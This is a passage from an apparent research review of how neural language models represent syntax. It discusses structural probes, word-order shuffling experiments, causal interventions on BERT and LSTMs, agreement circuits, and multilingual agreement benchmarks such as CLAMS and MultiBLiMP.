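| Shuffled word by word | 79.4 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Random words | 80.1 | 57.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

The last row gives the strongest reason to doubt probes. A model trained on random words cannot have learned English syntax, but a neural probe found the correct head for 80% of words from its vectors. Most of the probe's score must therefore come from word identity, word position and what the probe learned from the treebank. The probe scored only 7 points higher on a model trained on normal text. The agreement tests distinguished the two models much more clearly. Sinha and colleagues infer that tests without a trained probe reveal syntactic failures that probes miss.

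They also found that the shuffled model did almost as well as the normal one on many language-understanding tasks after further training, averaging 3.3 points lower on a standard set. They concluded that statistics about which words occur together explain much of the success of masked models.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that shuffling had not removed all information about word order. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a linear classifier to decide which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the shuffled one and 50% for a model without position vectors.

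Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also preserve some of their original order. If no word may keep its place, "The keys rattle" can only become "keys rattle The" or "rattle The keys", and each keeps one pair of neighbours in order. Ravishankar and colleagues found traces of order even when they shuffled the pieces, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

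The shuffled model's probe accuracy came closest to the normal model's on links between adjacent words and was worse on longer links. The shuffled model had evidently learned something about neighbouring words beyond which words occur together, which weakens the claim that co-occurrence statistics alone explain its results. The 80% probe score still isn't good evidence of syntax, since the model trained on random words did just as well.

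Word choice also contains information about order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a trained language model to find the most likely order for a scrambled set of words. Reordering the words this way removed most or all of the harm that scrambling did to performance on language tasks. But the most likely order is not always the actual one. The words of "The cat chased the dog" also make "The dog chased the cat", and only syntax shows who did the chasing. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that syntax concerns a sentence's actual word order, not the most likely one.

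### Which annotation scheme fits better

A probe trained on Universal Dependencies (UD) trees can only be scored against that scheme's annotation choices. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared UD with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), which treats function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries as heads. They trained structural probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a separate ELMo model for each language.

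On average, the probe attached 3 percentage points more words correctly with UD trees than with SUD trees in BERT's layer 7, and 4 points more when it used a mixture of layers. The advantage was over 10 points in Italian and Japanese. UD had no advantage in Basque, Turkish or Finnish, where SUD tended to fit better in some of BERT's layers.

Probes may fit UD trees better because the trees are flatter, rather than because the models organize sentences around content words. Probes are less accurate on deeply nested structure, and SUD trees are taller because function words add extra levels. The running example has a maximum depth of 3 in UD and 4 in SUD. Across the 13 languages, the extra height of SUD trees correlated at 0.82 with UD's advantage.

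Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes to check whether SUD trees are harder to learn in general. The parsers attached 89.9% of words correctly in UD and 89.6% in SUD, a difference that could be due to chance. So SUD is not much harder for a powerful parser, but it could still be harder for a structural probe. The probes' errors give UD some support. In UD, prepositions are easy to attach because they go to a nearby noun, but that noun must then be attached to whatever the whole phrase modifies, which is harder. If UD had only moved the difficulty from prepositions to nouns, nouns should have been harder to attach in UD than in SUD, and they were not.

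Perturbed masking, which recovers trees from BERT without a trained probe, gave the opposite result for at least one phrase, making "on" the head of "on Sunday". Together these findings don't show that the models follow one scheme.

### Distinctions that the annotation leaves out

Chen and Chin look for structure that neither scheme represents. In all 13 of their models, the pronoun and the lower verb were closest in the "think" question ("What did she think he ate?"), farther apart in the "see" question, and farthest apart in the "expect" question, although the intended tree distance is the same in all three.

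They explain this with phases. In Chomsky's Minimalist theory, a phase is a section of a sentence that becomes largely closed to further operations once it is complete. In their analysis, the "see" question has no phase boundary between the pronoun and the lower verb, while the other two questions have one. In the "think" question, a full clause also encloses both words. Chen and Chin assume that words inside the same completed phase have more similar vectors, and that this effect outweighs the effect of the boundary between them.

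That assumption weakens the prediction. One part of the account implies that the words should be farther apart in the "think" question, and another implies that they should be closer together, so the theory could have fit either result in the comparison with the "see" question. It more clearly predicts that the words should be closer with "think" than with "expect".

Chen and Chin tested that comparison with the same main verb in both questions, using "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?". In all 13 models, the distance was larger in the second question, by a median of 0.19 to 0.39. The main verb's meaning cannot explain this difference, but the extra word "to" could.

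They next left the words unchanged but replaced the model's early vector for one main verb, such as "expect", with its vector for another, such as "think", and measured the distances again. If phases matter, this swap should bring the pronoun and lower verb closer together and move "what" farther from the pronoun, and the opposite swap should do the reverse. All four changes occurred in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping two verbs that take the same kind of clause had smaller effects with no consistent direction. So in most of the models, the type of main verb affects how the later words are arranged, apart from any effect of "to" or the form of the pronoun.

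An ordinary dependency tree could still account for these results. Suppose the probe follows the analysis that attaches "him", but not "he", to the main verb. Suppose it also attaches "what" to the main verb, which is the nearer of the two verbs. The distances would then be:

| Question | Pronoun to lower verb | "What" to pronoun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did she see him eat? | 2 | 2 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 2 |
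| What did she think he ate? | 1 | 3 |

Going from "expect" to "think" brings the first pair closer together and moves the second pair farther apart, as the phase account predicts. The intervening "to" could explain the remaining difference between "see" and "expect". Training the probes on trees that treat the pronoun identically in all three questions would be a better test.

Either explanation requires the models to distinguish "think", which takes a full clause, from "expect" followed by "him to eat". That is a syntactic distinction, and the swap shows that it affects the vectors of later words even when those words stay the same. The evidence for phases in particular is much weaker.

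## Whether models use the structure that probes find

A probe may correctly recover the edge between "keys" and "rattle" from a model's vectors even though the model doesn't use that edge to predict "rattle". Erasing the edge from the vectors would then leave the prediction unchanged, so researchers use interventions like this to test whether a model relies on the information a probe recovers.

Phrase boundaries are an example of information that BERT encodes but does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the last layer of the smaller BERT to detect whether a word begins a phrase. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information from the vectors, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

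### Removing a property

Their method works in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector the part that the classifier uses. For a single direction w, the new vector is h′ = h − (h · w ÷ ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does more than one percentage point better than always choosing the commonest label.
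4. Pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Removing any directions from a vector can lower a model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In a second control, they gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

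The 94% accuracy comes from a test in which BERT receives the word it has to predict. The table gives results for the harder test, in which the word is masked.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted, intact (%) | Random directions removed (%) | Property removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |
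| Named entities | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Dependency label | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

BERT uses the 12 broad parts of speech to predict words. Removing information about them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, compared with 2 points for removing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when the model was given the labels again. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

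The dependency label is the property closest to the tree, but the result of removing it is uninformative. The method removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so nothing useful remained, and removing as many random directions did the same damage. In the easier test, removing the labels lowered accuracy from 94% to 7%, while removing random directions lowered it to 12%. Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that dependency information is important for predicting words may be true, but removing that information did little more damage than removing the same number of random directions.

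The method can also remove too little. It erases only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers sometimes made the property detectable again. The model may therefore use a property even if erasing it this way has little effect on predictions.

Information that a model does not use in one layer may matter in another. When the word was masked, removing phrase boundaries hurt performance most in layers 5 to 7, so BERT seems to use them before the last layer. Part-of-speech information mattered most at layer 12 and around layer 3 in the masked test, but in the unmasked test removing it caused the greatest loss, 41 points, at layer 11. These results do not fit a simple pipeline in which BERT processes parts of speech only in its early layers.

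### Changing a property

Researchers can also change a property's value instead of erasing it. This allows a more specific prediction, because the grammar determines which verb form should become more likely.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) changes whether BERT's vector for a word marks it as inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses this marking to choose between "is" and "are", then marking the verb as inside the clause should make BERT favour "are", which agrees with "officers".

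They used repeated classifiers, as in the removal method, to find eight perpendicular directions w₁, …, w₈ that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. If each w has length 1 and h_N is the part of the vector that lies along none of them, the two altered vectors are

- inside: h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |wₖ · h| wₖ
- outside: h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |wₖ · h| wₖ

where α = 4 strengthens the change. The verbs in the sentences used to find these directions were all in the past tense and did not show number, so the directions are unlikely to encode number itself.

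Ravfogel and colleagues altered the masked verb's vector in one layer, ran the remaining layers, and calculated the share of probability on the wrong form of "is" or "are". In sentences with an attractor, this error probability was 8% in the smaller BERT before any change. It rose by 14 points when they marked the verb as inside the clause in layer 7. Marking the verb as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, but the error was already low, so there was little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the reduction was up to 16 points.

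As expected, the changes had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changing random sets of eight directions had only small effects, with no consistent pattern. Directions found from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. This is good evidence that BERT uses a fairly general representation of relative clauses to choose verb forms. But this evidence covers only one part of the tree, and Ravfogel and colleagues left out clauses nested inside other clauses.

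The effects appeared only in the middle layers, although a probe could detect relative clauses in every layer. BERT's prediction of the verb form may be largely fixed by the upper layers. Ravfogel and colleagues also warn that later, non-linear layers may transform the altered vectors in ways that their linear method cannot track, so a missing effect is harder to interpret than an observed one.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, intervened on the tree more directly by changing vectors through the structural probe. They used ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If she saw both of them falling, the missing word is "were". If "the dog" begins a new clause, it is "was". Each reading has its own tree. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the vectors z in small steps to reduce its error L on the chosen tree:

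z ← z − η ∇L(probe(z), tree)

where η sets the size of the step. They then passed the new vectors through the rest of the model.

In the larger BERT, changing the vectors through distance probes moved the predictions in the expected direction. With a three-layer, non-linear distance probe, changing the vectors to match the tree for "were" raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14 and some others. Changes made through the depth probe had no consistent effect, although depth was also easy to read from the vectors.

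The shift towards plural verbs might not depend on the tree. Probes partly rely on agreement, so changing a probe's tree could also change information about number. A second set of sentences avoids this problem because the choice of missing word does not depend on number. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", a word such as "she" makes "the vet" the object of "scratched", while a word such as "suddenly" makes it the subject of "ran". Changing the tree again shifted the predictions as expected.

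Changes made through the non-linear probes had larger effects than those made through the linear one, and Tucker and colleagues take this as a reason to question the usual preference for simple probes. But a more flexible probe can also use more of the vector, so changes made through it may affect more than the tree.

Tucker and colleagues repeated the experiment on a BERT model further trained to answer questions. For instance, a sentence could begin "The smart women and rich men who were desperate", which leaves open whether the women were desperate too, and the model had to answer who was desperate. The probes could still read trees from this model's vectors, and the changes to the vectors produced the intended trees. But the model's answers did not consistently follow those trees, so it may encode a tree that it does not use for the task.

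*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes edits to internal representations in two tasks, turning sentences into the passive and changing a verb's tense. Edits that followed sentence structure usually worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

### Units that store number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how a network carries number from subject to verb. The network is an English LSTM trained by Gulordava and colleagues, with 1,300 units in two layers. Lakretz and colleagues set each unit to zero in turn and retested agreement. Two units stood out, unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%.

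| Sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Linzen's Wikipedia sentences | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

The design of an LSTM explains how one unit can do this. At each word, a unit updates a stored value C:

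Cₜ = fₜ × Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × C̃ₜ

Here f controls how much of the old value the unit keeps, C̃ is a candidate new value, and i controls how much of it the unit adds. To carry the number of "boy" past "cars", a unit has to store it at "boy" and then keep f close to 1 and i close to 0 until the verb. The two number units behave much like this.

The network also needs to control when the number units store and release a number. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity predicts how deep a word is in the sentence's tree. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, rises between the main subject and its verb, then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to both number units are exceptionally strong, and they push f towards 1 and i towards 0, so the number units keep what they have stored.

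This result links a trace of syntactic structure to the units the network needs for agreement. But unit 1150 seems to track only whether the main verb is still to come, which is far simpler than a tree. The evidence for its role is also weaker than for the number units, because removing it alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance. Removing all the units that predicted depth reduced accuracy more than removing random sets of the same size, although the difference was only marginally significant in one type of sentence.

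The network contains both a mechanism that is sensitive to structure and something like the nearest-noun rule. Besides the two long-distance number units, at least ten other units encode number, and these simply follow the most recent noun. Because of them, accuracy on short sentences such as "The boy greets the guy" hardly changed when Lakretz and colleagues removed either long-distance unit. When the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-distance units still almost always had the right number, so interference from the other units may have caused the error.

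### Agreement circuits in transformers

In transformers, a single unit often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each feature has a direction vᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is usually zero. The vector b is constant, and ε is the part of x that the features do not capture.

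They then looked for the features that influence agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. For a pair such as "The teacher" (x) and "The teachers" (x′), let m be log P(are) − log P(is). The effect of a feature is the change in m when it takes its value from the other input:

effect = m(x, with the feature set to its value in x′) − m(x)

The features with the largest estimated effects form a circuit. To test it, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value and calculated

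faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] ÷ [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where "nothing" means that every part has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the model's preference.

Across four sentence types, circuits with fewer than 100 parts accounted for most of the model's preference for the correct verb form. In the circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does…", some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verb forms. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. Much the same circuit handles prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The circuits for simple sentences and for verbs inside relative clauses overlap less with this one.

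Boundary detectors fit well with Ravfogel's results on BERT. However, the circuit that Marks and colleagues interpreted has 86 parts and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's preference. Some of those parts are uninterpreted remainders, the ε in the formula.

Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of the preference, which suggested that neurons were a poor way to describe the mechanism. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revised this conclusion. Marks and colleagues had measured the output of the small network in each transformer layer, after the activity of its neurons has been mixed together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing and used a better method to estimate their effects. With these changes, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B gave nearly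 perfect faithfulness on the same four sentence types.

Agreement therefore depends on a small part of even a fairly large model, at least in these sentences. But the test uses only four templates, and a small circuit could implement either one general rule or a few rules for particular constructions.

Timkey (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, intervened on attention heads that link verbs to their subjects and compared the results with the same intervention on random heads. The effect was only marginally larger for the subject-verb heads on one measure, but significantly larger on a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words. These heads do influence predictions, but the small difference on the first measure is a reason not to infer a head's importance from where it attends.

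### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested all 67 contrasts in BLiMP on seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each contrast, they used 500 sentence pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity at the end of a sentence differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. They then disabled those units and measured accuracy on the other 500 pairs.

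Setting the units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The loss varied widely between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek-7B to 20.91 in Gemma-3-4B. It was 12.72 points in Mistral-7B and between about 4 and 6 in four other models. The result also depends on how many units the researchers disable and how they disable them.

| Units disabled | Method | Loss, most responsive units (points) | Loss, random units (points) |
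| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | Set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 1% | Set to average value | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| 5% | Set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The responsive units matter more than random ones in every row, but the difference shrinks from about 6 points to 2 when the units are set to their average values. On average, therefore, there is moderate evidence that models rely specifically on these units. The evidence is strong for Gemma and Mistral and almost absent for DeepSeek.

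Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the same units respond to different contrasts. They compared agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns ("that chair"), and between reflexive pronouns and the nouns they refer to ("girls… themselves"). Each type of agreement shared on average 15% to 23% of its most responsive units with the other two, but only 6% to 8% with contrasts that do not involve agreement. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. No unit in any model was among the most responsive for all 67 contrasts, so the models do not seem to have all-purpose syntax units.

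Some of the shared units may respond to unexpected words in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in a sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that responded most to this change overlapped by 13% with the agreement units, only slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

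Kryvosheieva and colleagues then used Gemma to compare subject-verb agreement in 57 languages. Languages with more similar grammars shared more units. Across a larger set of 90 languages, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Overlap alone doesn't show that the shared units have the same function in both languages, and the researchers call for further interventions to establish how much these units matter for agreement. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a control that could help. It keeps the sentences the same but makes the target words arbitrary. An intervention that isolates a grammatical mechanism should not carry over to these arbitrary words.

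### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

If models rely on the trees that probes recover, we might expect models with more recoverable trees to do better on grammatical tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on their 32 models, which include GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and Llama 3.1. They trained three syntax probes on each model, along with the control probe that predicts how similar two words' GloVe vectors are. They applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a straight line:

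BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if probe score and BLiMP accuracy were unrelated. The last column gives the share of variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score explains. This share is adjusted for chance, so it can be slightly negative.

| Probe | What it predicts | β₁ | p-value | Variation explained |
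| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | Tree distances | 0.133 | 0.117 | 4.9% |
| Orthogonal structural | Tree distances | 0.127 | 0.157 | 3.5% |
| Head word | Each word's head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −3.3% |
| Control, on the structural probe's layer | GloVe distances | 0.127 | 0.165 | 3.2% |

None of the syntax probes significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP, and the structural probe predicted it barely better than the control probe did. A 10-point increase in UUAS was associated with an increase of only 1.3 points in BLiMP accuracy. When each of 13 grammatical phenomena was tested separately, the only syntax probes that significantly predicted accuracy were the two structural probes, and only on reflexive agreement. That result may be a coincidence, because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken" for no obvious reason.

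These results are good evidence that UUAS cannot replace a test of what a model does, but they don't rule out a modest relationship between the two. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level. Several of the models also belong to the same families, so they are not fully independent.

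A correlation across models is an indirect test of whether any one of them uses its tree. If all 32 models relied on equally good trees but some had learned the plural forms of rare verbs better than others, their BLiMP scores would differ for reasons that a syntax probe cannot detect. A strong correlation would also be ambiguous, because better training could improve both the trees and the predictions without the predictions depending on the trees.

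A model's vectors and its probabilities can also differ in how well they distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim compared how often their grammaticality probe and sentence probability favoured the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. The probe did up to 13 points worse than probability in small models but up to 7 points better in larger ones. The larger models may still use the information that the probe finds, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words and message are.

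Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing whether models use this structure by looking at individual sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical edge joins "prints" to "aggravate". If a model uses this edge to choose the verb form, it should tend to get the pair right when the probe recovers the edge and wrong when the probe misses it. They tested two difficult sets of agreement pairs and two of filler-gap pairs. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models. Unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time for a model that gets half of the pairs right.

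For whole trees, only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had at least five models whose UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

The mismatches are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model succeeds on a pair exactly when the probe recovers the right edge, but they may come from errors in the probe. In sentences like "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb, probes often attach the verb to the wrong noun, even though the model may represent the correct link in a form they don't detect. In the filler-gap pairs, a bias towards "that" can make a model fail even if it has linked "what" to the right verb. Changing the critical edge inside the models would help separate these explanations, but Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on them.

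## Agreement and syntax across languages

Most of the tests so far used English. With models trained on many languages, we can also ask whether a model handles the grammar of each language, and whether it represents their grammar in a shared way, so that the link between a subject and its verb takes a similar form in French and Finnish. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, since a model could learn each language separately and handle all of them well, or have one shared system and still make many errors in languages that were rare in its training data.

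### A shared space for trees

Researchers can test whether a model represents syntax similarly across languages by training a structural probe's matrix B on one language and applying it to another. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, did this with a version of the smaller BERT trained on text in 104 languages, using Universal Dependencies trees for eleven of them. The table gives the UUAS for six of the eleven languages and the average for all eleven.

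| Language | Left-to-right chain | Untrained network | Probe trained on this language | Probe trained on the other ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 57.1 | 49.8 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Czech | 45.4 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 77.8 |
| English | 41.5 | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 54.9 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| French | 46.4 | 61.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 |
| Chinese | 44.2 | 41.1 | 66.3 | 51.3 |
| Average of eleven | 47.9 | 52.9 | 76.8 | 70.4 |

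The untrained network keeps multilingual BERT's word and position vectors but has random weights in the layers above them, so it serves as the baseline that the 2019 experiments on BERT lacked. Training on text raised the average by 24 points.

A probe that had never been trained on the test language kept about 70% of the improvement over the stronger baseline, so the directions that encode trees in different languages must overlap a good deal. They overlap much less for Chinese, where the probe kept only about a third of the improvement. Some of the transfer may come from word pieces that languages such as English and French share. Chi and colleagues could not rule this out for every pair of languages, but they found some transfer between languages that share few pieces.

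They also tested whether the shared space depends on word order. They trained probes on languages that nearly always put adjectives before the noun, then tested them on French, which has both orders. The probes recovered 84% of the links to adjectives before the noun and 86% of the links to adjectives after it. This is limited evidence that the space doesn't depend on word order, because an adjective usually stands close to its noun in either order, and a probe that tends to link nearby words would do well on both.

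The labels of the edges provide a different kind of evidence, since the structural probe never receives them. For each edge, Chi and colleagues computed the difference between the two transformed vectors,

v = B(h_head − h_dependent)

and plotted these differences in two dimensions. Edges with the same Universal Dependencies label tended to form clusters, and the clusters contained edges from several languages. Subjects were separate from objects, for example. In the untrained network, the clearest clusters mostly corresponded to single words, with one for English "for" and another for French "pour".

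Some clusters were finer than the official categories, separating definite from indefinite articles. Others followed word order. Phrases that were neither subjects nor objects generally grouped with subjects when they came near the start of a sentence and with objects when they came elsewhere. Chi and colleagues judged the match with the official labels by eye, and the plotting method can make clusters look more distinct than they are. A simpler method of reducing the vectors to two dimensions showed no clear pattern.

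### Which nouns count as subjects

Languages differ in how they group subjects and objects. In "The lawyer chased the dog", "lawyer" is a transitive subject, because the verb has an object. In "The lawyer laughed", it is an intransitive subject. English treats both kinds of subject alike, as in "she chased him" and "she laughed". Basque gives intransitive subjects the same case as objects and transitive subjects a different one, a system called ergative. Hindi and Urdu are partly ergative.

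*Deep Subjecthood* (Papadimitriou et al., 2021) trained small classifiers to distinguish transitive subjects from objects in 24 languages, using multilingual BERT's vectors. At layer 10, classifiers trained on one language and tested on another were right 82.6% of the time on average. The paper then tested the classifiers on intransitive subjects, which were absent from the training data. Most classifiers usually labelled these as subjects, but those trained on Basque, Hindi and Urdu did so less often.

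For tests within Basque, noun endings could explain this, because a classifier that had learned to recognize the transitive-subject ending would reject an intransitive subject, which lacks it. That explanation works less well when the classifier is tested on a language with different endings or none. In those tests, training on one of these three languages still lowered the estimated probability of the subject label by 11 percentage points. The vectors therefore seem to reflect a language's case system even in sentences where that system makes no difference. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from only three such languages, and classifiers trained on Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also gave fairly low probabilities.

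The shared category is only partly grammatical. The classifiers gave no clear label to passive subjects, such as "lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". Among nouns with the same role, they were also about 16 percentage points more likely to label an animate noun as a subject than an inanimate one. Verbs agree with passive and inanimate subjects too, so a model would need more than this category to get agreement right.

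### Shared features in larger models

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for grammatical representations shared across languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained classifiers to detect grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in each language, using vectors from a middle layer. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the vectors into features and listed the 32 features that most affected each classifier.

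For the same category, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages with grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. However, the autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so they may have missed features specific to other languages, which would exaggerate the overlap.

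These removals show which features the classifiers rely on, but the model may rely on different ones. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore changed features while the models were translating between English, French, German and Turkish. Setting a single shared feature to an extreme value often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and usually left other categories unchanged. For some categories, one feature was not enough. The extreme values also sometimes produced nonsense, and some features that a classifier relied on had little effect on the translation.

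The models use some of the same features for number, gender and tense in several languages, which fits with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that agreement units overlap across 57 languages. But number, gender and tense are mostly properties of individual words. A shared feature for "plural" can indicate that "keys" is plural without indicating that it is the subject of "rattle".

### The same constructions in five languages

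A model with shared representations may still choose the wrong verb forms. *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models* (Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLAMS to test this, extending Marvin and Linzen's English agreement templates to French, German, Hebrew and Russian. CLAMS keeps seven constructions and leaves out those that only English has, such as relative clauses without "that". This makes accuracy easier to compare across languages than in the earlier four-language study of nonsense sentences, which used whatever constructions the treebanks contained.

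They trained one LSTM for each language on about 80 million words of Wikipedia, and another on all five collections together. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50. All rows but the last are for the single-language models.

| Position of the verb | English | French | German | Hebrew | Russian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to its subject | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 91 |
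| After a prepositional phrase | 63 | 74 | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| After a subject relative clause | 60 | 71 | 94 | 91 | 88 |
| After an object relative clause | 55 | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 |
| Average of all seven | 77 | 83 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Average, five-language model | 74 | 78 | 81 | 81 | 76 |

English had the lowest average. Mueller and colleagues had expected richer word endings to help, because they give a learner more frequent evidence about which words belong together. The researchers regard the results as moderate support for this idea.

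Training one model on five languages lowered average accuracy in every language, though they had also expected the model to benefit from similarities between the languages. The combined model had to fit all five languages into recurrent layers with the same number of units as those of a single-language model. Its lower scores show that languages compete for limited capacity, and a larger model might still benefit from the combination.

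Multilingual BERT did well on the English pairs, had mixed results in French and German, and did poorly in Hebrew and Russian. Yet the structural probe recovered more of the tree in Czech, a close relative of Russian, than in any other language Chi and colleagues tested. The two studies tested different Slavic languages, but the contrast is a reason not to infer a model's agreement accuracy from how much of the tree a probe recovers.

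CLAMS also has a small vocabulary, like Marvin and Linzen's templates. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) reports only 126 different words in the roughly 40,000 grammatical Russian sentences in CLAMS.

### MultiBLiMP and the Turkish plural

Writing templates by hand is also too slow for dozens of languages. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built pairs from real sentences automatically:

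1. Search the Universal Dependencies treebanks for verbs with a noun as subject.
2. Check that the language requires the two to agree in number, person or gender.
3. Replace the verb with a form that breaks the agreement, using the treebanks and UniMorph, a database of word forms.
4. Keep at most 100 pairs of each type, balancing the choice of words, the distance between subject and verb, and the presence of attractors.

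The second step is essential because agreement can be optional. In Turkish, "The boys are walking" can be "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar", with a plural verb, or "Oğlanlar yürüyor", with a singular one. In the Turkish treebanks, a plural subject before the verb takes a plural verb only 16% of the time, compared with 99% in Dutch. A program that counted the singular verb as an error would give a very low score to a model that had learned Turkish well, because the model would usually favour the singular.

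Jumelet and colleagues therefore estimated, for each language, feature and word order, the probability

P(the verb has value x | the subject has value x, word order)

and tested whether it was above or below 0.9. They discarded a type of pair if the probability was significantly below 0.9, as with Turkish plural subjects. Turkish singular subjects passed, with 97.5%. They kept types for which the treebanks were too small to decide, so the evidence for obligatory agreement is incomplete in some languages. For 87 of the 101 languages, at least one type of agreement passed the test.

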